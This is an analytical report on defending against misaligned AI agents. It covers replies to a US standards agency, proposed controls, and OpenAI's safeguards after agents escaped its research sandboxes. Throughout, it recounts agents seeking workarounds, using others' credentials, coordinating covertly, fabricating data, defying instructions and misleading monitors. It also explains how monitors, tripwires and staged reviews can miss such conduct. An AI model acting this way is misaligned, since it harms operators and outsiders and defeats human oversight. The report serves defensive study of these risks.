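The survey's main experimental evidence is also about a different problem, models that have backdoors in CAISI's terms. In the research it cites, experimenters trained models to misbehave in response to a hidden trigger, and ordinary safety training failed to remove the behaviour. The research shows that hidden misbehaviour can survive safety training, but not that it arises without someone planting it.

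The survey distinguishes such triggers from drift, in which an agent with long-term memory gradually departs from its intended behaviour as it works. A test before deployment can't find drift that hasn't happened yet, but monitoring across many sessions could. The survey recommends examining the model's internal workings to find hidden triggers, because monitoring can't reveal them until something sets them off. An agency could do that before granting access, so the survey's claim applies at most to tests that look only at behaviour.

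## Defences proposed to the US standards agency

A company that rents a model from its developer usually can't examine the model's internals, so it depends on controls around the model. In March 2026, CAISI received more than 80 substantive replies to its request for information (docket NIST-2025-0035), many of them proposing such controls. Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) surveyed the replies in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, written for the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank. In NIST's own summary, published in May as NIST AI 800-5, Riggs and colleagues report wide agreement that security concerns are holding back the adoption of agents.

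Most respondents focused on attackers. Wallsten and Oh Lam found that respondents treat prompt injection through web pages, emails and other outside material as the top threat. A defence against prompt injection may do nothing to stop a misaligned agent that nobody has attacked, so each proposal needs a separate check for such agents.

### Filters for hostile input

Filters scan what an agent reads for hidden instructions, but they are unreliable even against the attacks they target. Attacks are so rare that most alarms are false, as Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, a version of the reply from the AI search company Perplexity. Suppose one document in 10,000 contains an attack, and a filter catches 99% of attacks but also flags 1% of harmless documents. In a million documents, it would flag 99 attacks and about 10,000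 harmless documents, so only about 1% of its alarms would be real.

Defences can also fail because attackers adapt. The reply from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, cites a study of 12 defences that had reported near-zero failure rates against fixed attacks. Attackers who could adjust their methods succeeded more than 90% of the time (Hayum, Egan and Withers, 2026, *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents*).

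With an uncompromised model, a filter has nothing to find. An agent that backdates a support ticket may have read only ordinary text.

Some more elaborate defences share this weakness. In a design called CaMeL, one model plans the agent's steps before the agent reads anything from outside, and conventional software holds the agent to the plan. An email therefore can't add a step, but the planning model can still write a bad step itself. CaMeL also restricts where data can go, for example by allowing messages only to approved contacts, and this restriction works whether an attacker or the model chose the recipient.

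Hayum and colleagues want developers to change models' own tendencies by teaching them why certain behaviour is wrong, an approach that worked well when Anthropic retrained Claude on situations like its blackmail scenario. But they say that doing this reliably is still an open problem, and that monitoring and other controls must deal with any misalignment that remains after training.

### Narrow permissions and short-lived credentials

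Wallsten and Oh Lam report that respondents most often recommended combining least privilege, isolation and supervision at runtime. Supporters of this combination include the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton and the software companies Palo Alto Networks and Red Hat.

Writing for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, Mallah (2026) proposes strict limits on AI agents' permissions in *NIST RFI Response*. Operators would grant each permission for a defined action, and it would expire unless renewed. An agent could not pass its permissions on. Agents today commonly hold broad credentials that last indefinitely, which Mallah calls "a basic design failure, not a convenience tradeoff".

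Suppose a company issues 200 credentials a day. If each expires after an hour, about eight work at any given moment, compared with 18,000 if each expires after 90 days. An agent looking for a way around an obstacle is much more likely to find a working credential if they last 90 days. These limits don't depend on the agent's motive, so they work as well against an uncompromised model as against a hijacked one.

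Mallah considers permission limits well established in cybersecurity but "severely underimplemented" for agents. One reason may be the difficulty of writing them. Li and colleagues warn that fine-grained permissions need complex policies that are hard to specify, verify and maintain. They suggest that operators start with role-based access control, a method NIST researchers developed that grants permissions according to job role, and then limit the total risk an agent can take.

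*Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), likewise proposes "risk budgets" for long jobs. In Bouke's model, tighter permissions help less when an agent can keep trying, and a limit on total risk addresses this weakness. Both proposals are still ideas for research.

### Isolation

Isolation limits what an agent can reach when other controls fail. Cognition AI, which makes the coding agent Devin, recommends virtual machines over containers, a lighter way of separating programs. Each virtual machine runs its own copy of the operating system's core, while containers on the same computer share one, so a flaw in that shared core can let a program escape its container.

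Stronger barriers around the agents would have done little in the incidents of 2026. Anthropic's test agents had an internet connection that nobody meant to leave open, and OpenAI's agents escaped through a package service they had permission to use. Mallah's recommendation to restrict network traffic to explicitly authorized destinations is more relevant because it would have closed Anthropic's accidental connection. It would not have been enough at OpenAI, where the weak point was a permitted destination.

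Many tools for building agents already include a basic sandbox, as Li and colleagues note, but they generally lack a full system for separating the privileges of several agents. Isolation works even when no attacker is involved, but a deployed agent needs some outside connections to be useful, and each one is a possible way out.

### A separate identity for each agent

If an agent works under an employee's account, the logs may not show which of them took an action, and blocking the agent also blocks the employee. The identity company Okta, the communications company Twilio and others therefore want each agent to have its own verifiable identity, with limited permissions that an operator can revoke immediately. Wallsten and Oh Lam found agreement that NIST's existing digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents.

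An identity helps people find out whose agent it is and cut it off, which would have been useful to Hugging Face, but it doesn't stop the agent from doing harm. OpenAI's agents also used other people's credentials, and an identity system that accepts a credential from whoever holds it can link an agent to the wrong owner.

Identifying agents across companies is the least developed part of the proposals. Hayum and colleagues explain that Google's Agent2Agent protocol secures the connection between two agents but doesn't reveal to either one which model the other runs. They propose that developers or cloud providers sign statements about the agents they host. The signature would show who made the statement, but not whether it was true. The scheme also may not work for a downloadable model that someone runs on their own machine.

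NIST has started to work on agent identity. In August, Fisher (2026) argued in *Back to the Future* that agents need a strong identity foundation. The second post in the series, Booth's (2026) *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, followed in October.

### Fixed rules outside the model

A fixed rule is conventional code that checks actions before they happen and blocks forbidden ones, whatever the model has written. It might list the tools an agent can use or limit how many files the agent can delete. Li and colleagues rate fixed rules and human confirmation as the most mature defences, because agent products already use both widely.

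Mallah argues that these rules should come before any AI supervisor, since a fixed control "cannot be deceived because it does not reason". Mallah also cites research in which supervision by another model failed as the supervised model became more capable than its supervisor. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body for advanced AI developers, wants to combine fixed controls with defences that can reason about a situation.

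There is a good case for the combination, because a fixed rule covers only what its author foresaw. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the software trade group BSA told CAISI that "static policy enforcement" is difficult because agents switch between tools. Even perfect enforcement of the rule against destructive git commands wouldn't have stopped the PocketOS agent from deleting the storage volume.

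### Human approval scaled to the stakes

Several companies want a person to approve an agent's most consequential actions. Docusign warns of a $1 million renewal going through without a checkpoint. Mallah would set the level of oversight according to how independently the agent works, how much authority it has, where it operates and whether anyone can undo the action.

Li and colleagues warn that if an agent asks for approval for everything, users may see too many requests and approve them without reading. They suggest that the agent ask only when the estimated risk passes a level the user has chosen. This is sensible as long as the estimate doesn't come from the agent alone, since Mythos 5 lowered its own estimate of the risk when Anthropic questioned it.

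Hayum and colleagues warn that an agent creates "merely an illusion of oversight" if it takes 50 actions and presents three for approval. They want developers to define when an agent must ask for approval and to make those rules the default, because most users won't set up their own.

Approval is therefore common, but it isn't clear how well it works. Princeton University's reply calls collaboration between people and agents "woefully under-theorized and under-measured". CCC and CRA (2026), two US computing research organizations, want NIST to turn the phrase "human-in-the-loop" into testable practices. For coding agents, these would include naming accountable people, setting points where a person must review the work, and defining criteria for judging whether the review is adequate.

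Human approval can stop an uncompromised model as well as a hijacked one, as long as something other than the model decides when approval is needed and the person sees the action the agent will actually take.

### Logging and monitoring

FAI addresses the case of an agent that has valid credentials and permissions but departs from its authorized purpose. It proposes treating oversight during operation as a separate technical layer and measuring how far an agent moves from its stated purpose over a long job.

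FAI also wants a standard way to report near misses, including blocked attempts. These reports would help an operator estimate how often its agents try to exceed their limits, which is the variable *a* in Bouke's model.

Ordinary alarms can miss an uncompromised agent, because it may do harm through a series of permitted steps. Mallah therefore suggests treating a steady build-up of credentials, data and knowledge of the organization as a warning sign, even if no single step breaks a rule. Logs would need to record the agent's plans and every use of a tool, in a form that reveals tampering. For riskier agents, Mallah wants monitors that can shut an agent down without waiting for a person.

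Many respondents consider monitoring essential, but Wallsten and Oh Lam report that some, including the nonprofit Partnership on AI and the software company Splunk, find the standards for it underdeveloped. Reading an agent's chain of thought also carries a risk. Hayum and colleagues cite OpenAI research in which penalising a model for bad thoughts taught it to hide them but did not stop the misbehaviour.

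They also describe a way to monitor actions before they happen. The operator has the model produce several possible next steps and picks the least suspicious. If each of five candidates independently has a 45% chance of being harmful, the chance that all five are harmful is about 2%. At 95%, that chance rises to about 77%, so the method does little to stop an agent that is nearly certain to misbehave. It might still expose such an agent, since five suspicious candidates out of five would be a warning. The method assumes that the monitor can recognise a harmful step.

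Investigators may also lack records, because some business customers pay for arrangements under which the AI provider stores none of their data. Hayum and colleagues suggest voluntary guidelines under which providers would keep basic data on agents' activity for a minimum period, such as 30 days. That period may be too short, since Anthropic's earliest known break-in happened in January 2026 and the company didn't find it until August.

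### Rollback

Rollback restores files, settings or records to an earlier state, and works the same way whether an attack, a misaligned action or a mistake changed them. Researchers at Princeton University consider it especially important where an agent's output takes effect without human review.

Mallah calls rollback underdeveloped given how fast companies are deploying agents. Better software won't fully solve the problem, because nobody can recall an email that someone has read, and a settled payment may have set off other transactions. Mallah therefore puts more weight on preventing irreversible actions, by having agents prefer reversible ones and by holding any action that affects outsiders until someone has checked it.

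This makes rollback a better defence for integrity and availability than for confidentiality. Railway could restore PocketOS's database, but restoring a backup would not undo the leak of a blueprint to a competitor.

### An agent that finds a stray credential

Suppose a company asks an agent to update the prices on its website, but the agent's login has expired. While looking for another way in, the agent finds a token in an old file. An employee created the token months ago to edit the website, but it also gives access to the customer database. Nobody planted the token, and the agent is only trying to finish its task.

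| Defence | When it helps | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Never, because the file contains no hostile instruction | Always |
| Short-lived credential | The token has expired | The colleague set no expiry date |
| Narrow permission | The token opens only the website | The token opens more than the colleague needed |
| Isolation | The agent has no connection to the database | The agent's task requires a connection to the same server |
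| Separate identity | The database accepts the token only from the colleague | The database accepts it from anyone and records the colleague's name |
| Fixed rule | The rule blocks every database command | The rule names only certain commands |
| Human approval | Software asks a person before the agent enters a new system | The agent decides whether to ask |
| Monitoring | The monitor cuts off the first unusual connection | The monitor only sends an alert, and the damage takes seconds |
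| Rollback | The agent changed or deleted records | The agent exposed records to outsiders |

Narrowing the agent's own permissions isn't enough here, because the token grants the extra access. The company would have to apply least privilege to every credential the agent might come across, including those that people made for other purposes. That is a much bigger job than configuring one agent, but it would also protect against thieves and hijacked agents, because the database would reject an expired token no matter who used it.

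### Extending existing standards or writing new ones

The most common position in the docket is that NIST should extend its existing standards. Wallsten and Oh Lam list Amazon, Microsoft, Hitachi and several trade associations among those that want supplements for agents rather than a separate framework. The standards they would extend include NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and SP 800-53, its catalogue of security and privacy controls.

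Mallah also wants to extend the existing frameworks, but thinks they have large gaps. They are designed for software that responds predictably, and they don't settle whose authority prevails when an agent's user, developer and platform disagree. They also don't cover behaviour that appears only when many agents interact, so an organization could approve each agent separately and still have an unsafe group.

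Researchers at Princeton University recommend drawing on practices from industries where equipment failures can kill. They argue that NIST's frameworks deal with adversaries but don't fully cover unreliable agents. One standard they recommend as a model is ISO/PAS 21448, which covers unsafe behaviour in cars even when every component works as designed. An uncompromised agent with valid credentials can likewise behave unsafely without any component failing.

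The comparison fits mistakes better than it fits misaligned goal pursuit. OpenAI's agents kept looking for ways around their limits, whereas a faulty brake doesn't look for another way to fail after an engineer blocks the first. Safety engineering can help estimate how often an agent will make mistakes, but defending against an agent that searches for workarounds also requires the methods security engineers use against intruders.

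### Incidents without an intruder

According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, Anthropic and Microsoft told CAISI that official definitions of an incident don't fit an authorized agent that causes harm. The definitions come from the Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA) and SP 800-61, NIST's guide to incident response. A security team that looks only for unauthorized access could find no intruder and close the case.

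In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency closed part of this gap with federal guidance titled *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. "Super intelligence" is the federal government's new official term for AI, and CAISI has changed its name to match.

The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise an operator's policies, controls or security measures. The policies can be explicit or implicit, and "uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. This definition fits an uncompromised model much better than one built around intruders. It also does not require intent, so a serious mistake could count.

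The document's ten practices range from preparation to public reporting. One is to verify and strengthen containment before restarting agents. In July, OpenAI's agents were back on the internet a day after it resumed its tests, which supports this practice. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes the document as the government's most detailed guidance on securing sandboxes during model tests. The guidance is mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents, although it may also apply to companies that deploy them. Because it is voluntary, it does not change the definition in FISMA.

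### Voluntary guidance or rules

Trade associations, including BSA, TechNet and the Consumer Technology Association, asked for voluntary guidance that adjusts to the level of risk and doesn't prescribe particular methods. NIST couldn't impose much more than that on its own because, as CCC and CRA note, it has no power to mandate adoption.

Mallah wants the government to require incident reports from developers or deployers above a certain size or capability. Companies have reasons to keep incidents quiet, so voluntary reporting would be incomplete. Events since March partly support this. Anthropic searched its old tests and published what it found only after OpenAI's disclosure, though no law required it to do either. Mallah also thinks clear legal liability would do more than anything else to get companies to adopt security measures.

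Researchers at Princeton University point to aviation, where anonymous reports have led to large safety improvements. That system is designed to encourage candour, while Mallah's proposal aims to ensure that incidents get reported. A mandatory scheme might produce more reports but less frank ones, so the choice depends partly on whether regulators need more to count incidents or to understand them.

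A voluntary standard may also be closer to binding than it looks. Wallsten and Oh Lam argue that courts could treat a NIST standard as the measure of reasonable care, and that insurers and government buyers could require it. If NIST adopted one company's design for agent identity, that company would gain a lasting advantage over competitors who had to build to it. ACT, an association of app developers, was the only respondent to raise the effect on competition directly. It warned that guidance written for the largest companies could shut out small ones.

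### The cost to usefulness

All these controls can make an agent less useful. Li and colleagues note that agents often need broad access to files, databases and credentials. Discarding every document a filter flags can make an agent much less useful, and constant requests for approval defeat the purpose of automation.

Hayum and colleagues expect that without better security frameworks, adoption of agents will either stall through excessive caution or continue unchecked until a serious breach forces a disruptive correction. Limiting the use of agents could also weaken defenders. CCIA (2026), the Computer & Communications Industry Association's reply, describes how agents can make security teams more efficient by sorting and investigating threats under human supervision.

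It makes sense to start with the controls that interfere least with an agent's work. Expiry dates on unused credentials barely reduce its usefulness, while requiring human approval for every step can remove most of the benefit of having an agent.

### NIST's planned overlays for agents

NIST had begun to adapt its standards before CAISI issued its request. In August 2025, it released a concept paper for a set of control overlays, which tailor controls from a general catalogue, in this case SP 800-53, to a particular use. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes an overlay as a fully specified set of controls with supplementary guidance.

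The plan includes five overlays, two of them for agents. One would cover single agents, for which DHInsights gives the examples of coding assistants and office copilots. The other would cover several agents working together. The remaining three overlays are for generative AI, predictive AI and AI developers.

NIST has made slow progress on the overlays. When it updated the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, on 20 October 2026, the page listed only one outline, for predictive AI. It had no draft for either kind of agent, fourteen months after the concept paper. The overlays will be optional, and NIST says organizations can borrow "as many – or as few" suggestions as they like.

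It is also unclear how much the agent overlays will cover uncompromised models. Of the three other NIST documents they will draw on, one deals with attacks on AI systems and another with deliberate misuse. The draft update to the first, which NIST (2026) released on 9 November, focuses on attacks against agents and ways to reduce their effects. But the SP 800-53 controls at the centre of the overlays include limits on access, which work whether or not there is an attacker.

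## OpenAI's safeguards after the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI added controls to its own research systems while NIST was still preparing guidance on agents. In July 2026, right after the Hugging Face incident, it stopped its most advanced models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It reviewed each kind of work separately before letting it resume. In August it published a plan to isolate agents better, monitor more of what they do, change how it trains them and respond faster when they misbehave.

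OpenAI had another reason for the plan besides the incident. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that on 7 August the company determined that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might have hacking abilities at the "Critical" level of its safety policy. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never paused development over safety before. The safety policy had already committed OpenAI to a pause for a model at that level.

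### Isolation and network limits

OpenAI now designs its research systems assuming that an agent may take over any single part of them. Code from high-risk agents must run inside virtual machines, behind two separate sets of network controls. One surrounds the sandbox and the other the wider cluster of servers, so an agent that gets past the first should still face the second.

The benefit of using two safeguards depends on how independent they are. If each fails once in 100 attempts and the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 attempts, but if one stolen credential opens both, they fail together close to once in 100. OpenAI therefore wants to prevent agents from changing their own network limits, and to isolate or replace the shared services that agents can still reach.

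In July, agents got onto the internet through a package service they had permission to use. The plan bars high-risk work from reaching the internet directly or through another system, except for a service that supplies cached web content. That exception needs close attention because some of the agents that created a repository on Hugging Face in May had gone through OpenAI's web cache.

OpenAI is also adding tripwires, which are decoys that should raise an alarm when an agent touches them. These could be especially useful during hacking tests, where the usual signs of an attack look normal, because an agent has no legitimate reason to touch a decoy outside its assigned target.

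### Monitoring and its computing cost

OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It also requires monitoring for any use of Astra with tools.

The monitoring starts with small detectors that check a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. The investigators look for unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

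OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, though the figure varies a lot between kinds of work. If monitored work made up 30% of all the computing OpenAI uses to run models, monitoring would add about 6% to the total.

Reviewing in stages saves money, since a reviewer as large as the agent it monitored would roughly double the total cost if it read everything. But dangerous episodes that the first stage misses never reach the later ones. If three stages each recognise 90% of the dangerous episodes that reach them, the whole system catches only about 73%.

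Checking internal activity and actions also makes the system less dependent on what a model writes. Anthropic's monitor largely missed Mythos 5's conduct because it accepted the model's written reasoning that nothing was real. Written reasoning may also become less useful. In November, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) reported an OpenAI study of two abilities that make a chain of thought harder to rely on: solving problems without writing out the steps, and controlling what those steps contain. Better base models and some design changes strengthened the first ability, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could strengthen the second. The study calls these imperfect measures, but concludes that chains of thought will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

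### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting concerning activity. The most severe alerts, such as a likely violation of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

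An hour could therefore pass between detection and a pause even if everyone met the targets. The agent may have started the activity much earlier, because the hour is counted only from when the monitors flag it. The pause also depends on people carrying it out.

The biggest change is that when staff are unsure about a severe alert, they must now pause the run unless they can show that the alert is false. On 27 June, staff let the ExploitGym run continue after an alert that was correct. Under the new rule, they would have had to pause the run if the alert counted as severe enough, because they could not have shown it to be false.

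On 19 July, agents read OpenAI's stored secrets about two hours and 40 minutes after the alert and took full control of a server just under four hours after it. Under the rule, a pause within an hour would have come before both. This again assumes that OpenAI would now treat such an alert as severe and that responders could stop every run quickly. In August, OpenAI was still developing the tools to stop runs quickly.

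An hour is short compared with the nearly 13 hours agents took to spread from one Hugging Face server to several groups of servers, but it is far too long to stop a deletion like the one at PocketOS. Preventing damage that fast requires a control that checks commands before they run.

The rule's main drawback is false alarms. Suppose OpenAI gets 50 severe alerts a month, of which two are real, and staff dismiss 40 of the 48 false ones in time. They would pause work ten times, eight of them needlessly. If each pause holds up expensive research, staff will be tempted to call doubtful alerts false. OpenAI wants severe problems to eventually trigger a fully automatic shutdown, which would remove that temptation but could stop work for every false alarm.

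### Who decides and who gets told

OpenAI is adding a procedure for misaligned behaviour to its existing incident response plan. The procedure will set severity levels, determine which teams must respond and clarify who can make the main decisions: pausing or ending an activity, isolating systems, notifying affected outsiders and approving a restart. The technical report lists these decisions but not the role responsible for each one. Much of the procedure was still in development when OpenAI published the report.

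Clear authority over restarts could have helped in July, when agents were back on the internet a day after OpenAI resumed its hacking tests.

The new procedure should also make staff more likely to pass warnings beyond their own team. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, stresses that the team that noticed the message board in May did not stop the work or tell senior staff. OpenAI plans to make unauthorized coordination between agents one of the triggers for escalation, so staff who saw such a board again would have to report it.

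In September OpenAI added a procedure for disclosing safety incidents to the public. According to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), any employee can flag a suspected case for review. OpenAI promises to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, or 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases involving other companies will generally take longer. An incident like the one at Hugging Face would therefore have no fixed deadline for a full account, although OpenAI may issue an initial notice. Employees who want a case published can appeal to senior leadership if they are overruled.

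The six incidents OpenAI disclosed that day went back to October 2025. In one, a model searched for other people's exposed credentials and made up earnings data it couldn't find. In another, agents working together uploaded a workbook to public hosting sites despite an instruction to use only local files. The incidents were much smaller than the July intrusion, but they involved the same kinds of harm to integrity and confidentiality.

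### Changes to training

OpenAI's training changes target the conduct behind the July incident. It is making wider use of automated graders that judge how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did. These graders reward an agent for recognising that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Other training teaches agents to distrust unauthorized instructions and to stay within their original permissions during long jobs, even if they come across exposed credentials or "persuasive peers".

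Teaching agents to stop has the most support from evidence outside OpenAI, because Anthropic's research model always quit an impossible task when it could do so without penalty. But an agent that gives up too readily is less useful, and Anthropic's employees found another version of Mythos 5 much more usable than the one trained to accept failure.

OpenAI is also setting thresholds for intervening during training. Depending on how serious a model's misbehaviour is, staff would contain it immediately, correct it during the run or fix it before the next one. It will also evaluate models it never plans to release, such as the one behind most of the July intrusion and those it uses to teach other models.

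OpenAI's retrospective tests covered other safeguards, so they don't show whether the new training works. Even a good result on ExploitGym might not mean better behaviour in other situations, since training Claude on near-copies of the blackmail scenario improved its score but not its behaviour elsewhere. OpenAI acknowledges that future incidents may look different and says its priority is to develop techniques that also work on unforeseen problems.

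### Tests of the safeguards after the fact

OpenAI checked whether safeguards missing from the July tests would have made a difference. Most of them were already available to its customers.

| Safeguard | Where it applies | OpenAI's finding | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters against dangerous hacking requests | Standard customer use | Would have flagged ExploitGym work as unsafe | They would also block the test itself |
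| Production instructions and software | OpenAI's own products | Can cut attacks on infrastructure more than a hundredfold | The rate before the cut |
| Second model reviewing risky actions | Codex, in a mode OpenAI recommends | Would have flagged most dangerous actions in each run tested | What an agent would do once blocked |
| New monitoring | Research systems | Would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach | How often it raises false alarms |

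The hundredfold drop is the hardest result to interpret. OpenAI created the test after the incident and describes the experiments as preliminary. Its technical report attributes the drop to the instructions and software of Codex, its coding agent, while its shorter post names ChatGPT instead. OpenAI compared the product's setup with the simpler instructions it uses to test research models, but doesn't say how often those models attacked infrastructure. A drop from 20% to 0.2%, for example, would still leave about 20 attacks in 10,000 runs.

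The harm might also fall less than the number of attacks does. In July, one agent could find a set of credentials and share them with hundreds of others, so a few willing agents could still have given many others access. But a few willing agents might also never have found each other. A test of how often a model attacks can't settle this unless it also reproduces the contact between agents.

The second model, which OpenAI calls auto-review, checks actions that need elevated permissions before an agent carries them out, and blocks risky ones or asks the user to confirm them. OpenAI ran it on records of the incident, so blocking an action could not change what the agents did next. A live agent might have stopped when blocked, or it might have looked for an action that auto-review would allow. The July agents usually looked for another way, so the share of recorded actions that auto-review flagged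 may overstate how well it would have contained them. That share could also understate the benefit, if blocking one early step would have prevented everything that followed.

The monitoring result is encouraging because an alert a day ahead would have left plenty of time to apply the 30-minute rule. But OpenAI was testing the system on an incident it already understood, and it used its review of the records to improve its monitor's detection of the kinds of behaviour involved. It doesn't say how much these improvements contributed to the "more than a day" figure. A monitor that flagged every sign of hacking would also have raised an alert, since ExploitGym consists of hacking. The false-alarm rate of OpenAI's monitor on harmless runs of the same test would show whether staff could have relied on the warning.

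All these results come from OpenAI, and none shows how the safeguards would handle an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour. Given these results, the safeguards would still probably have greatly reduced the damage in July, because they work in different ways and several would have had to fail for the same damage to occur.

Letting people who know the system try to get past it is a more demanding test. Rein and Kaufman (2026) reported gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring as it stood on and before 21 July in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, which METR published in October. They did not assess later changes. OpenAI had widened the monitoring's coverage by mid-August, and its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a later version with four automated layers followed by a human response.

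### Customers' agents and research systems

OpenAI can't use all of its customer safeguards in research. Filters that block hacking requests would make it impossible to measure how well a model can hack, and production instructions might lower the model's score. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, therefore assigns each setting its own main defences. During research, OpenAI relies on sandboxes to contain models. When its staff use models internally, it tests the models' alignment and monitors them closely. For customers, it adds protection against misuse.

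Some customer safeguards could still work in hacking tests. Telling a model to attack only its assigned target doesn't necessarily make it worse at attacking that target. Anthropic now asks its outside testers to state such limits. OpenAI could also have a second model review only actions that reach beyond the target.

The hundredfold figure may not apply to a company that builds its own agent on an OpenAI model, because such a company usually writes its own instructions and software. Unless these set limits similar to those in ChatGPT or Codex, the agent may behave less cautiously. The new isolation in OpenAI's research clusters mainly protects OpenAI itself and outsiders such as Hugging Face. It won't help the company, because its agent runs elsewhere.

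Mowshowitz sees some good practical steps in the plan but thinks OpenAI is wrong to treat the problem as mostly a practical one. Fried and Sabin report that many security experts have argued that basic controls could have prevented many of these incidents. Both views can be right, because better network limits might well have stopped the July intrusion but would not have made the agents less likely to attempt it. That tendency matters more in a customer's office, where an agent needs connections to email, files and payment systems that a research sandbox can do without.
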